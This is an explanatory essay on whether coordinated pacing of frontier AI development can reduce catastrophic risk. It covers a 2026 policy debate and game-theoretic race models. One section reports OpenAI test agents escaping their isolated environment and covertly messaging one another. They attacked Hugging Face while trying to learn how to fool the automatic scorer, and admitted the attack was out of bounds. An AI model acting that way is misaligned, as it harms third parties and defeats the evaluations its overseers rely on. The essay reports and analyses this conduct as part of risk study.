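# Can deliberate governance of advanced AI keep its benefits and reduce the risk of catastrophe?

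## The question, the people who disagree about it, and the ideas needed to follow it

Deliberate governance of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means using laws, agreements or joint standards to set the pace and safeguards of AI development, partly to reduce risk. The alternative is to leave both to competition, with each company deciding how fast to train and release new models based on its money, its rivals and its own caution. Researchers have argued for years over which approach would turn out better. In 2026 the argument reached heads of government, and leaders of the largest AI companies publicly took sides, several in favour of slowing down.

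The dispute is mostly about *transformative AI*, meaning AI that could change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Hardly anyone involved denies the benefits. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years (Amodei, 2026). His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, did the most to start the dispute.

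Alongside its benefits, advanced AI carries *catastrophic tail risk*, the risk of unlikely outcomes that would be disastrous and hard to reverse, such as mass death or loss of human control. Some people in the dispute think disaster is likely, so for them "tail" understates the risk. Most harm from AI is not catastrophic. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and much of what it documents is fraud, blackmail and similar harm. As examples of catastrophic risks, Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, point to engineered viruses that spread before anyone can deploy a defence, models that escape their developers' control, and a single company gaining far more power than everyone else.

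*Frontier developers* are the companies that train the most capable models of their time. *Competitive pressure* is their incentive to move faster, or spend less on safety, because a rival may otherwise get ahead. To *pace* AI is to slow the growth of its capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. A *pause* is a temporary stop to training more capable models.

### How danger adds up over time

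A danger that lasts calls for different arithmetic from a danger that comes once. The basic quantity is the *hazard*, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Cut a period into many short slices. The chance of getting through one slice is 1 minus the hazard times the length of the slice, and the chance of getting through the whole period is the product of all these. As the slices shrink, the product approaches exp(−H), where H is the hazard summed over the period. The chance of a catastrophe at some point is what remains:

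P = 1 − exp(−H)

If the hazard is 1 percent a month for a year, H is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and P is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11 percent. P is slightly below 12 percent because a first catastrophe can happen only once. Over five years, the same hazard gives about 45 percent. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured the hazard from AI, but they show why a danger that looks small in any one month can matter a great deal if it persists.

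The hazard can be split into two parts. *State hazard* is the danger of having a model of a given capability in existence. It grows with time because every month someone may steal or misuse the model, or the model may act in ways its developer never wanted. *Step hazard* is the danger of moving to a more capable model, whose behaviour nobody has yet seen. It comes once per step, and waiting before the step reduces it only if people use the time to make the step safer.

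Suppose today's models carry a state hazard of 0.1 percent a month and the next step would add 0.05 to H. Waiting a year adds 0.012, so it lowers the total risk if a year of safety work cuts the step's hazard by more than that, or about a quarter. The next model's own state hazard also matters. If more capable models are more dangerous, waiting delays that added danger. If they would mostly help defenders, against cyberattacks or epidemics for instance, waiting prolongs an exposure that the new model would have ended. Much of the disagreement about slowing down is about these quantities, though the people involved seldom put it that way.

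### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents when they got out of their closed computing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An *agent* here is an AI model that carries out a task on a computer over many steps, with little or no human direction.

The test was a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and those 198 account for 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI meant to keep apart, had discovered a way to leave each other messages. Between 8 and 13 July they sent more than 70,000 messages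 and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. They were looking for clues to how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the others. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds but went ahead with it.

It gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were trying to evade. OpenAI was also slow to catch it. One of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know what that meant, and the alert that exposed the full episode came only on 19 July. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The episode is therefore a fair illustration of state hazard,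 because the danger began when the model existed and ran, well before any customer could use it.

The investigators' account seems reliable enough for its main findings, especially because OpenAI's own version agrees on the essentials and doesn't make anyone look good. Two of the investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one came from the safety group Redwood Research. They took no payment, spent six days at OpenAI and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. However, OpenAI could redact non-public information from their text, and their investigation did not cover the events of May and June.

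It is less clear what the incident means. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it might be the last such warning. Amodei granted that no one was hurt and the damage was minimal, but argued that a swarm with the same inclinations and greater abilities could have been catastrophic. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. The inclinations are documented, but the growth in abilities is a forecast. The newsletter writer Alberto mentions a more mundane explanation, that hacks like this one come from ordinary negligence across the industry. OpenAI's account of unsolvable tasks, reduced safeguards and missed signs in May lends this some support. If negligence is the main cause, the remedy is better security and monitoring, and slowing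 training would be an indirect way to get it.

### From an open letter to a public quarrel

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, staff of the frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures the next day, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and 1,324 by 2 August, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. That would be a form of *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, and it could advance capabilities faster than anyone can understand or control them. But the signatories also wrote, as quoted by thezvi, that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

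They asked only that the United States government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, so that the option would exist if the world needed it. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by pressing on whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had both held back.

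Pressure grew over the following weeks. In early September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws wrote in a letter (New York State Assembly, 2026) that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Two Anthropic researchers publicly warned that AI could lead to human extinction.

Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. It argued for slowing down because AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what could go wrong. The essay proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic promised at once and wanted governments to require of the others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help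 where competition law stood in the way. The third step was to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that anyone could verify it. In 2023, when the nonprofit Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause, Amodei had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. The essay argued that by 2026 an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

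In replies collected by The Indian Express, the rivals mostly agreed, at least in principle. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit independent evaluators too, but added the next day that companies need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details were unfinished, and pointed to DeepMind's own proposal for an industry-wide standards body. By contrast, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought competition and liability already give every company enough reason to train its models safely without a joint plan, according to TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears* (2026).

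President Donald Trump rejected an AI slowdown outright. He told reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and called the companies' fears "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

The reaction in China was also negative. Amodei had also urged tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on *distillation*, the training of one model on another's outputs, which lets a follower copy part of a leader's progress. The state-backed newspaper Global Times saw these measures as the essay's real purpose and called it a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’ tactic* (2026). China's foreign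 ministry warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" could disrupt efforts to govern AI worldwide, according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*. Within days, both governments whose consent a global agreement would need had rejected the idea. The US government objected that slowing might help China, while the Chinese government thought the proposal looked like a scheme to hold China back.

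### Where people stand

Those who want a ban or a pause point out that a modern model's behaviour emerges from automated training rather than line-by-line programming, so its developers cannot inspect and correct it as they would ordinary software. They argue that no one should build a system far more intelligent than people if no one knows how to make it safe, and that pacing development would only delay the danger. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports building it.

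Supporters of pacing reply that today's models are the best available material for learning how to make the next ones safe, and that a full stop would give up the benefits and perhaps the lead over China as well. Amodei's version therefore limits the slowdown. As Kumari (2026) describes it in *AI slow down*, democratic countries have to stay ahead of China, so they can slow only as much as their lead allows. Some critics accept the danger but object to who proposed the plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a race to the bottom makes harm more likely but doubts that the industry should police itself, least of all under the guidance of the company that is winning. Aidan Gomez of the Canadian AI company Cohere called the prospect of market leaders writing the rules "a cartel by any other name".

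Others would regulate lightly and focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents no matter whose model causes them. They can cite what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, in which a government that acts too early may lock in rules that do not work, but one that waits for proof may leave people exposed. They can also point out that the evidence on runaway progress is unsettled. Mother Jones reports that in November 2026, METR concluded that development at Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly thanks to AI, while OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure of its own models. Anthropic had redacted the most important data behind METR's figure, so outsiders cannot easily tell which company's result is the better guide. Better security in laboratories and computer networks is worth having in either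 case.

The accelerators think slowing down is the more dangerous course, because delayed cures would come too late for some people and a rival government with better AI might use it for coercion or war. Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia, who puts the chance of the world ending by 2030 at zero, adds that the law already holds companies responsible for the damage they cause. Huang and Trump also question the motives of companies that ask for regulation. Their suspicion may be justified, but it has no bearing on whether the models are safe.

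### The claims that the case needs

The case for deliberate governance rests on five claims, and it needs all of them.

1. Competition makes developers go faster, or spend less on safety, than they would choose together. If Zuckerberg and Sacks are right that each company can slow down when it sees fit, a joint limit has little to add. OpenAI did interrupt the training of its GPT-6 Astra model for about two weeks in 2026 without one.
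2. Extra time lowers the risk. It will not if developers spend the time on something else, or if the lessons that matter can come only from models that do not exist yet.
3. Delay costs less than it saves. This fails if the benefits forgone, counted in lives as well as money, outweigh the reduction in the chance of catastrophe.
4. Slowing down does not hand the lead to someone less careful. If it does, the step to more capable AI happens anyway, in worse hands.
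5. Some policy can make developers comply. A limit that nobody can verify or enforce binds only the companies that would have behaved well without it.

If each of the five claims had an 80 percent chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 percent. Acting can still be justified at those odds if the possible loss is large enough, which is roughly why Fist and Khan favour measures that would do little harm if the danger turns out to be exaggerated. But the claims are not really independent, and a policy that makes one more likely to be true can make another less likely. For example, a limit on American companies alone would be far easier to enforce than a treaty with China, but also far more likely to let a Chinese developer catch up.

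## How competition can make every developer move faster than all would choose together

A company that causes an AI catastrophe would suffer from it too, which gives every developer a reason to be careful. Several researchers have built models of AI races to work out why competition might lead developers to hurry anyway. The models cannot predict what Anthropic or OpenAI will do, but they show which features of a race make it more dangerous than the racers themselves would like.

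### A race in which cutting safety buys speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this competition. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

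A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a safe AI first, the team gets 1 − e, where e is *enmity*, a measure of how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − D, for an expected payoff of about s − D. Alternatively, it can concede and get (1 − e)s. It concedes if

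(1 − e)s ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The highest safety level the leader can sustain is therefore D/e, because the follower would gain by undercutting anything higher. If D/e is 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates it with the payoffs written out.

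With a lead of D = 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If e falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent. In the second case, both teams would do better if they could bind themselves to full safety. The leader would still win, because its lead in capability would be unchanged. Its payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5. At e = 1, though, the follower gets nothing either way, so it has no reason to sign. An agreement is therefore hardest to reach between rivals who most dislike the prospect of each other winning.

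The formula suggests that a larger lead or less enmity would make a race safer. In a related model, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, found that a large enough subsidy to one developer lets it both win and be safe. Bova and colleagues instead study how to reduce enmity. If every company pledges part of any enormous future profits to good causes, they have less to compete for, and the effective value of e falls.

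Extra competitors usually raise the risk of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and some maximum. With n teams, the average gap between the top two is that maximum divided by n + 1, so a race with more teams tends to be closer. With a maximum of 1 and e = 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. Knowing capabilities can also raise the risk. If the two teams know nobody's capability, even their own, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Additional teams lower the risk, however, when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than corner-cutting, because only weak teams take the risk of cutting corners and a weak team rarely wins against many competitors.

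The model covers a single round, and capability is fixed from the start, so it is more useful for understanding how much safety a company sacrifices to win than how fast the whole field moves.

### Prizes and shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how fast labs choose to develop AI. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines three labs that divide their compute (chips, data centres and electricity) among serving customers, capability research and safety research, with safety's share fixed at 5 percent. The more compute a lab puts into capability research, the sooner it gets through the *takeoff period*, which runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

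A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys all of them. If they survive, each has a business, and one also wins commercial leadership, which is worth three times as much as one of those businesses. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning leadership but doesn't guarantee it. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time.

A lab that arrives a month sooner raises its chance of the prize from about 33 to 35 percent, which is worth 2.5 percent of everything it expects to own. It also gets its money a month earlier, worth another 0.25 percent. But arriving sooner adds danger. If all three labs took a month longer, the hazard summed over the takeoff would fall by an amount v. One lab waiting alone achieves only a third of that, so it waits only if v/3 is at least 2.75 percent, or v is at least 8.25 percent.

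Under a *common rule*, a limit that binds every competing developer at once, no lab loses ground by waiting, because its rivals wait too. The labs get the whole of v and lose 0.25 percent from a month's delay. Labs acting separately require 33 times as much safety from a month of delay as they would if they acted together.

Part of this difference is the *hazard externality*, the risk that one developer's speed creates for everyone else. When a lab speeds up, it endangers all three businesses but counts only the danger to its own. The rest of the difference comes from competition for the prize. A lab that gets ahead improves its odds of winning only by lowering its rivals' odds, so the labs as a group gain nothing from hurrying.

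| Situation in Gan's model | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs under the common rule they would choose | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs, each counting all the harm from its own speed | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
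| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

(Gan does not state the 37 months; the figure follows from the model's formula for arrival dates.)

The gap between 18 and 69 months comes from cutting capability research to 0.06 percent of compute. That almost stops the research, so the rule is closer to a pause than to pacing. Gentler limits cause little delay because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever the labs decide. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent delays the end of the takeoff by only about four months. The version with at most 12 months of delay seems a better guide to what governments might accept, and it still leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

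Spending more on safety reduces the risk, but racing cancels part of the benefit. When every lab's safety share rises to 25 percent in Gan's model, racing labs put all their remaining compute into capability research, and the risk falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the risk would be 4.1 percent. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, will not slow the race.

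The share of the danger that Gan attributes to the contest depends on which problem is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33 percent, and the contest then accounts for only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The contest's average share is 65 percent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the harm from its speed gives three times the relative weight to every reason for hurrying, including the prize. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest explains 69 percent of the gap when removed first, 20 percent when removed second and 44 percent on average. In both versions, fixing either problem alone would close most of the gap,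 so an imperfect policy can still be worth having.

### What Gan assumes, and where the calibration fails

Gan takes the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. To set how much safety researchers learn in a month, Gan uses a guess from the same example that risk would fall to 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan also assumes that half the danger is state hazard and half step hazard, that three quarters of it comes in the second half of the capability scale, and that the prize makes up half of the industry's value. Gan did not estimate any of these figures from the behaviour of real companies.

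Gan adjusted how strongly the prize attracts labs until racing labs would choose to spend 50 percent of their compute on capability research, the figure assumed at the start. The model therefore shows only how much companies would gain from a common rule if they are racing for commercial leadership, not whether they are racing or whether that is their reason.

No strength of prize produces the assumed race if the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, a threshold within the 9-to-18-month range of the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the same stretch. In a very short takeoff, each month spent at a given capability is so dangerous that hurrying has its own safety benefit, and a lab would do better either to almost stop or to go as fast as it can. The same problem arises if state hazard makes up more than about 79 percent of the danger, or if the assessment regime would leave the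 risk above about 49 percent.

Gan's account of why labs race also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5 to 10 percent, but they did not ask about a full-speed takeoff, which is presumably more dangerous than the average future, so the comparison is loose. Still, many people who doubt the case for slowing down would put the risk below 11.8 percent, and on their estimates the account fails. Labs facing so little danger would not necessarily behave well, because impatience and the hazard externality would be enough to push them past 50 percent without any prize.

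The finding that labs race faster than they would choose together holds up better than the explanation based on the prize. When Gan shortens the takeoff to 9 or 12 months without changing the pull of the prize, the labs put as much compute into capability research as the model allows, and removing the contest still closes over 90 percent of the gap.

### More labs, open publication, and one lab holding back

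In Gan's model, adding a third lab turns a fairly slow race into a fast one, and adding a fourth pushes research to its maximum speed. Each additional lab gives the others one more rival to take the prize from and reduces the share of the harm that each lab takes into account. These results assume that the total danger at a given speed is the same however many labs there are. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as the field grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

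Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result in a different way in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks.) They hold the industry's total resources fixed and divide them among more and more firms. As the number of firms grows, each shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Past a critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI would, on average, leave them worse off. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

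Whether limits on chips or money would help also depends on that critical number of firms. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI. It lowers the risk when there are few firms, because they spend enough of the extra on safety, but raises it when there are many. A government that restricts compute in a market of two or three developers could therefore increase the risk. The same economists also see benefits in consolidation, so their findings suggest a tension between strong competition and a safe race.

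There is hardly any direct evidence on how the number of competitors affects safety. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play a race game in groups of up to five, and unsafe choices did not rise steadily with group size. However, models that could recite the rules sometimes lost track of the state of the game, so the result is weak evidence either way.

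In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from one shared frontier. No lab could get ahead, so there would be no contest. Each lab would also bear the full danger its research added, because that research would advance everyone's frontier. The labs would therefore slow to the pace of the common rule without being told to. In practice, labs publish late and omit some findings, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out.

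Half-open publication might even backfire. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, anything that narrows the leader's advantage also lowers the level of safety it can maintain and still win. If there is no gap, safety falls to zero. The two models disagree because Gan's labs have no other way to win once they share a frontier, while Armstrong's teams can still get ahead by reducing safety. Companies that share their research could still compete on how soon they release a product, so Armstrong's model seems the safer one to plan for.

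A lab that holds back alone reduces the risk, but by much less than a common rule would. If one of Gan's three labs cuts its research to 0.06 percent, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is about 27 percent of what the common rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise expect rivals to slow down when one firm makes a convincing commitment. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with the rest of a lab's value, and by speeding up if it is small. With three labs, the dividing line is a prize three times as large as that value, which is exactly the ratio in Gan's baseline.

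A promise by all three labs to go slowly would not hold either, because each could gain by breaking it. This may explain why staff and executives at competing companies asked for a joint limit in the summer of 2026. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms can want common rules out of self-interest, since the rules relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety.

### Why a shared disaster may deter nobody

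Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, that the threat of a catastrophe, however severe, will not make companies wait if it would hurt everyone equally.

Two players are deciding whether to deploy AGI. It is worth A to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other, it costs I to deploy, and it is safe with probability q. If it is not safe, both players lose C. The expected payoffs are:

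- deploy first: qA − (1 − q)C − I
- wait while the rival deploys: −(1 − q)C

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − q)C, appears in both lines, so subtracting one from the other cancels it and leaves qA − I. The player deploys if that difference is positive, so the size of the disaster has no effect on the decision.

For example, suppose A is 100, I is 10, q is one half and C is 1,000. The expected payoff is −460 for deploying first and −500 for letting the rival do so, so the player deploys. If C is 10,000, the payoffs are −4,960 and −5,000, so deploying first is still better by 40. If neither player deployed, both would get zero. Tan calls the range of values in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and it widens as C grows.

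The algebra is correct, but it assumes that C is the same for both players and that catastrophe is equally likely whoever deploys. If a player thinks its own system is safer, a larger C perversely makes it keener to deploy first. For example, if it gives its own system a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 50 percent, deploying first reduces its expected loss by 0.1 × C. Tan attributes this reasoning to Amodei, Altman and Musk, who have each justified their company's part in the race by citing the dangers of leaving it to others. A player that thought its own system was more dangerous would hold back, but companies seldom say that about their systems.

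The comparison also depends on the assumption most open to doubt, that the rival will deploy if the player waits. If waiting might lead the rival to wait too, the alternative to deploying is that neither deploys, and the size of the catastrophe matters again. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), for instance, two equally advanced firms can both pause.

In Gan's model, labs take catastrophe into account, but not enough. Each lab adds its own danger to the total, so a lab that slows down makes everybody a little safer. In Tan's model, a player that holds back does not reduce the danger, because an equally dangerous system arrives anyway. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident looks more like Gan's case, because a second company running a similar model would have added to the danger. Tan's result may fit a final race between two governments better than it fits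 the present competition among companies.

### What companies lose from accidents

There is a good argument for Zuckerberg's view that companies already have enough reason to be careful about ordinary accidents, which lose them customers and damage their reputations. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several firms that build products on one provider's language model, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice. Accidents raise a firm's costs, so a firm with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. This competition generally makes the firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

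The provider of the underlying model, by contrast, may spend too little on safety, because downstream firms get part of the benefit without fully paying for it. Frontier developers are often such providers. Tsoy's analysis covers only smaller errors, not catastrophic risks, so it supports Zuckerberg's view about chatbots but doesn't address the question on which he and Amodei disagree.

Markets reward safety only when customers can see it and the company itself suffers from the harm it causes. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, doubted in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that either condition would hold for advanced AI. Buyers cannot inspect a complex model, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. The International AI Safety Report adds that companies have less reason to prevent harm that is spread across many people, delayed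 or hard to trace. It also notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival.

In the race models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Gan, a developer that causes a catastrophe loses everything it has at stake, which is as much as any lawsuit could take. Yet it still moves too fast. Its rivals lose everything too, so caution gives it no advantage over them.

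In Tan's model, a loss that falls only on the company responsible works better than a shared one. If the deployer in the example above alone had to pay a penalty of 100 when its system turned out to be unsafe, deploying first would have an expected payoff of −510, against −500 for waiting, so the player would wait. A shared loss of 10,000 did not have that effect. But the penalty works only if the company is solvent and a court exists when payment is due, which is why Tan wants companies to post the money in advance. Tan calculates that a full remedy would need a penalty of twice C, more than any company or government could pay.

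*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether the risk of losing their own earnings restrains people in a race. It paired 338 people online as rival companies. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the risk that a player who won or tied would lose all their earnings. For someone who always chose unsafe development, that risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

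Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no detectable difference to how often people played unsafe. The rival's last move better predicted unsafe play, which was more likely after the rival had played unsafe. People were also more likely to play unsafe when they were falling behind. This seems to count against the idea that private losses are enough to deter unsafe play.

The experiment is weaker evidence than that suggests. Every participant had a rival, so it cannot show how people would have played without one. The findings about rivals and falling behind came from exploratory analysis after the planned comparisons had produced none. Under the rules, only players who won or tied risked a setback, so somebody who expected to lose could take the higher payments from unsafe play at no risk. This may account for some of the recklessness of people who were behind. Real companies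 that fall behind still have to answer to customers, investors and regulators.

A better objection to the race models is that being first may not be worth much. Askell and colleagues accepted this possibility, because companies that enter later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. In Gan's model, if the contest is half as sensitive to speed, racing labs cut capability research from 50 to 8 percent of compute, the takeoff lasts 29 months and the risk falls to 49 percent. If it is twice as sensitive, they go as fast as they can. How much customers and investors will reward the first company matters more to the size of the problem than the exact number of labs, and economists could study it now.

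Short delays barely reduce a lab's chance of winning. By Gan's formula, a lab that falls two weeks behind two evenly matched rivals has its chance fall from 33.3 to 32.5 percent, so OpenAI's two-week interruption in training GPT-6 Astra is no evidence against Gan's model. Zuckerberg and Sacks may be right that a company can stop for a few weeks when its own AI frightens it, but by the same formula, falling a year behind would halve its chance of winning, to about 17 percent.

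## When rivals restrain themselves without being forced to

Armstrong and colleagues, like Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, assume that companies choose their speed and safety only once. Real companies watch each other for years and can change course when a rival does, so a company that slows down can hope that others will follow. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, and he replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* (2026).

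If each company would rather stop when the others stop, enforcement may be unnecessary as long as they can see one another stop.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which appeared less than two weeks after Amodei's September essay, the same two economists work out when companies that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace on their own. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), which they can change at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and pausing does not remove this risk until the threshold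 reaches the more capable firm's level.

A firm's profit at any moment is exp(aA − bB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. The constant a measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and b how much it loses from its rival's. Since a is larger than b, both firms earn more when both advance. If both race, each firm's profit grows at the rate a − b.

Suppose the firms start level, exactly on the threshold, and the hazard above it is a constant h. Both discount future profits at the rate r. Measured in multiples of current annual profit, the two simplest futures are worth:

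- both pace at speed g forever: 1/(r − g(a − b))
- both race forever: 1/(r + h − (a − b))

The hazard appears in the second line as if it were extra discounting, because a disaster would cut off all later profits. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if its denominator is no larger, which simplifies to

h ≥ (1 − g)(a − b).

The left side is the danger the firms avoid by pacing, and the right side is the growth they give up.

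For example, if a is 0.2, b is 0.1 and r is 0.3 a year, and safety advances at half of full speed, pacing is worth 4 years of current profit. (These numbers keep the proportions of an example in the paper, scaled down to make sense as annual rates.) Racing is worth about 4.3 years of current profit if the hazard is 3 percent a year, but only 3.6 if it is 8 percent. The two are worth the same at 5 percent.

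This calculation compares joint payoffs, so it shows which future the firms would pick if they could choose together. It does not establish an *equilibrium*, a set of plans in which neither firm can gain by changing its own plan while the other keeps to its plan. A firm that broke away would do very well if its rival kept pacing, so Fudenberg and Koh give the firms a plan in which whoever falls behind races to catch up. Because each firm sees the other's speed immediately, a firm that breaks away never gains a real lead and ends up with no more than the racing payoff. They prove that under this plan, pacing becomes an equilibrium at the same cutoff, (1 − g)(a − b).

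Racing can also be an equilibrium. When both firms slow down, each loses some growth but gets part of it back because its rival is slower too. A firm that slows alone gets nothing back, so it gives up growth at the full rate of (1 − g)a. Unless the hazard is higher than that rate, even a leader, whose restraint would remove the danger for a while, prefers to race against a rival that never slows. In the example, this second cutoff is 10 percent a year. When the hazard is below 5 percent, the firms can only race. Above 10 percent, a plan to race no matter what is no longer credible, and between the two cutoffs the firms may either race or slow down.

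Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because the firms would have to give up less growth. If safety advanced at 70 percent of full speed instead of 50 percent, the cutoffs would fall to 3 and 6 percent.

### A stag hunt, if the danger is high enough

In the middle range, what a firm does depends on what it expects its rival to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, to which Axios compared the companies' problem, each player prefers restraint if it is confident the other will show it too.

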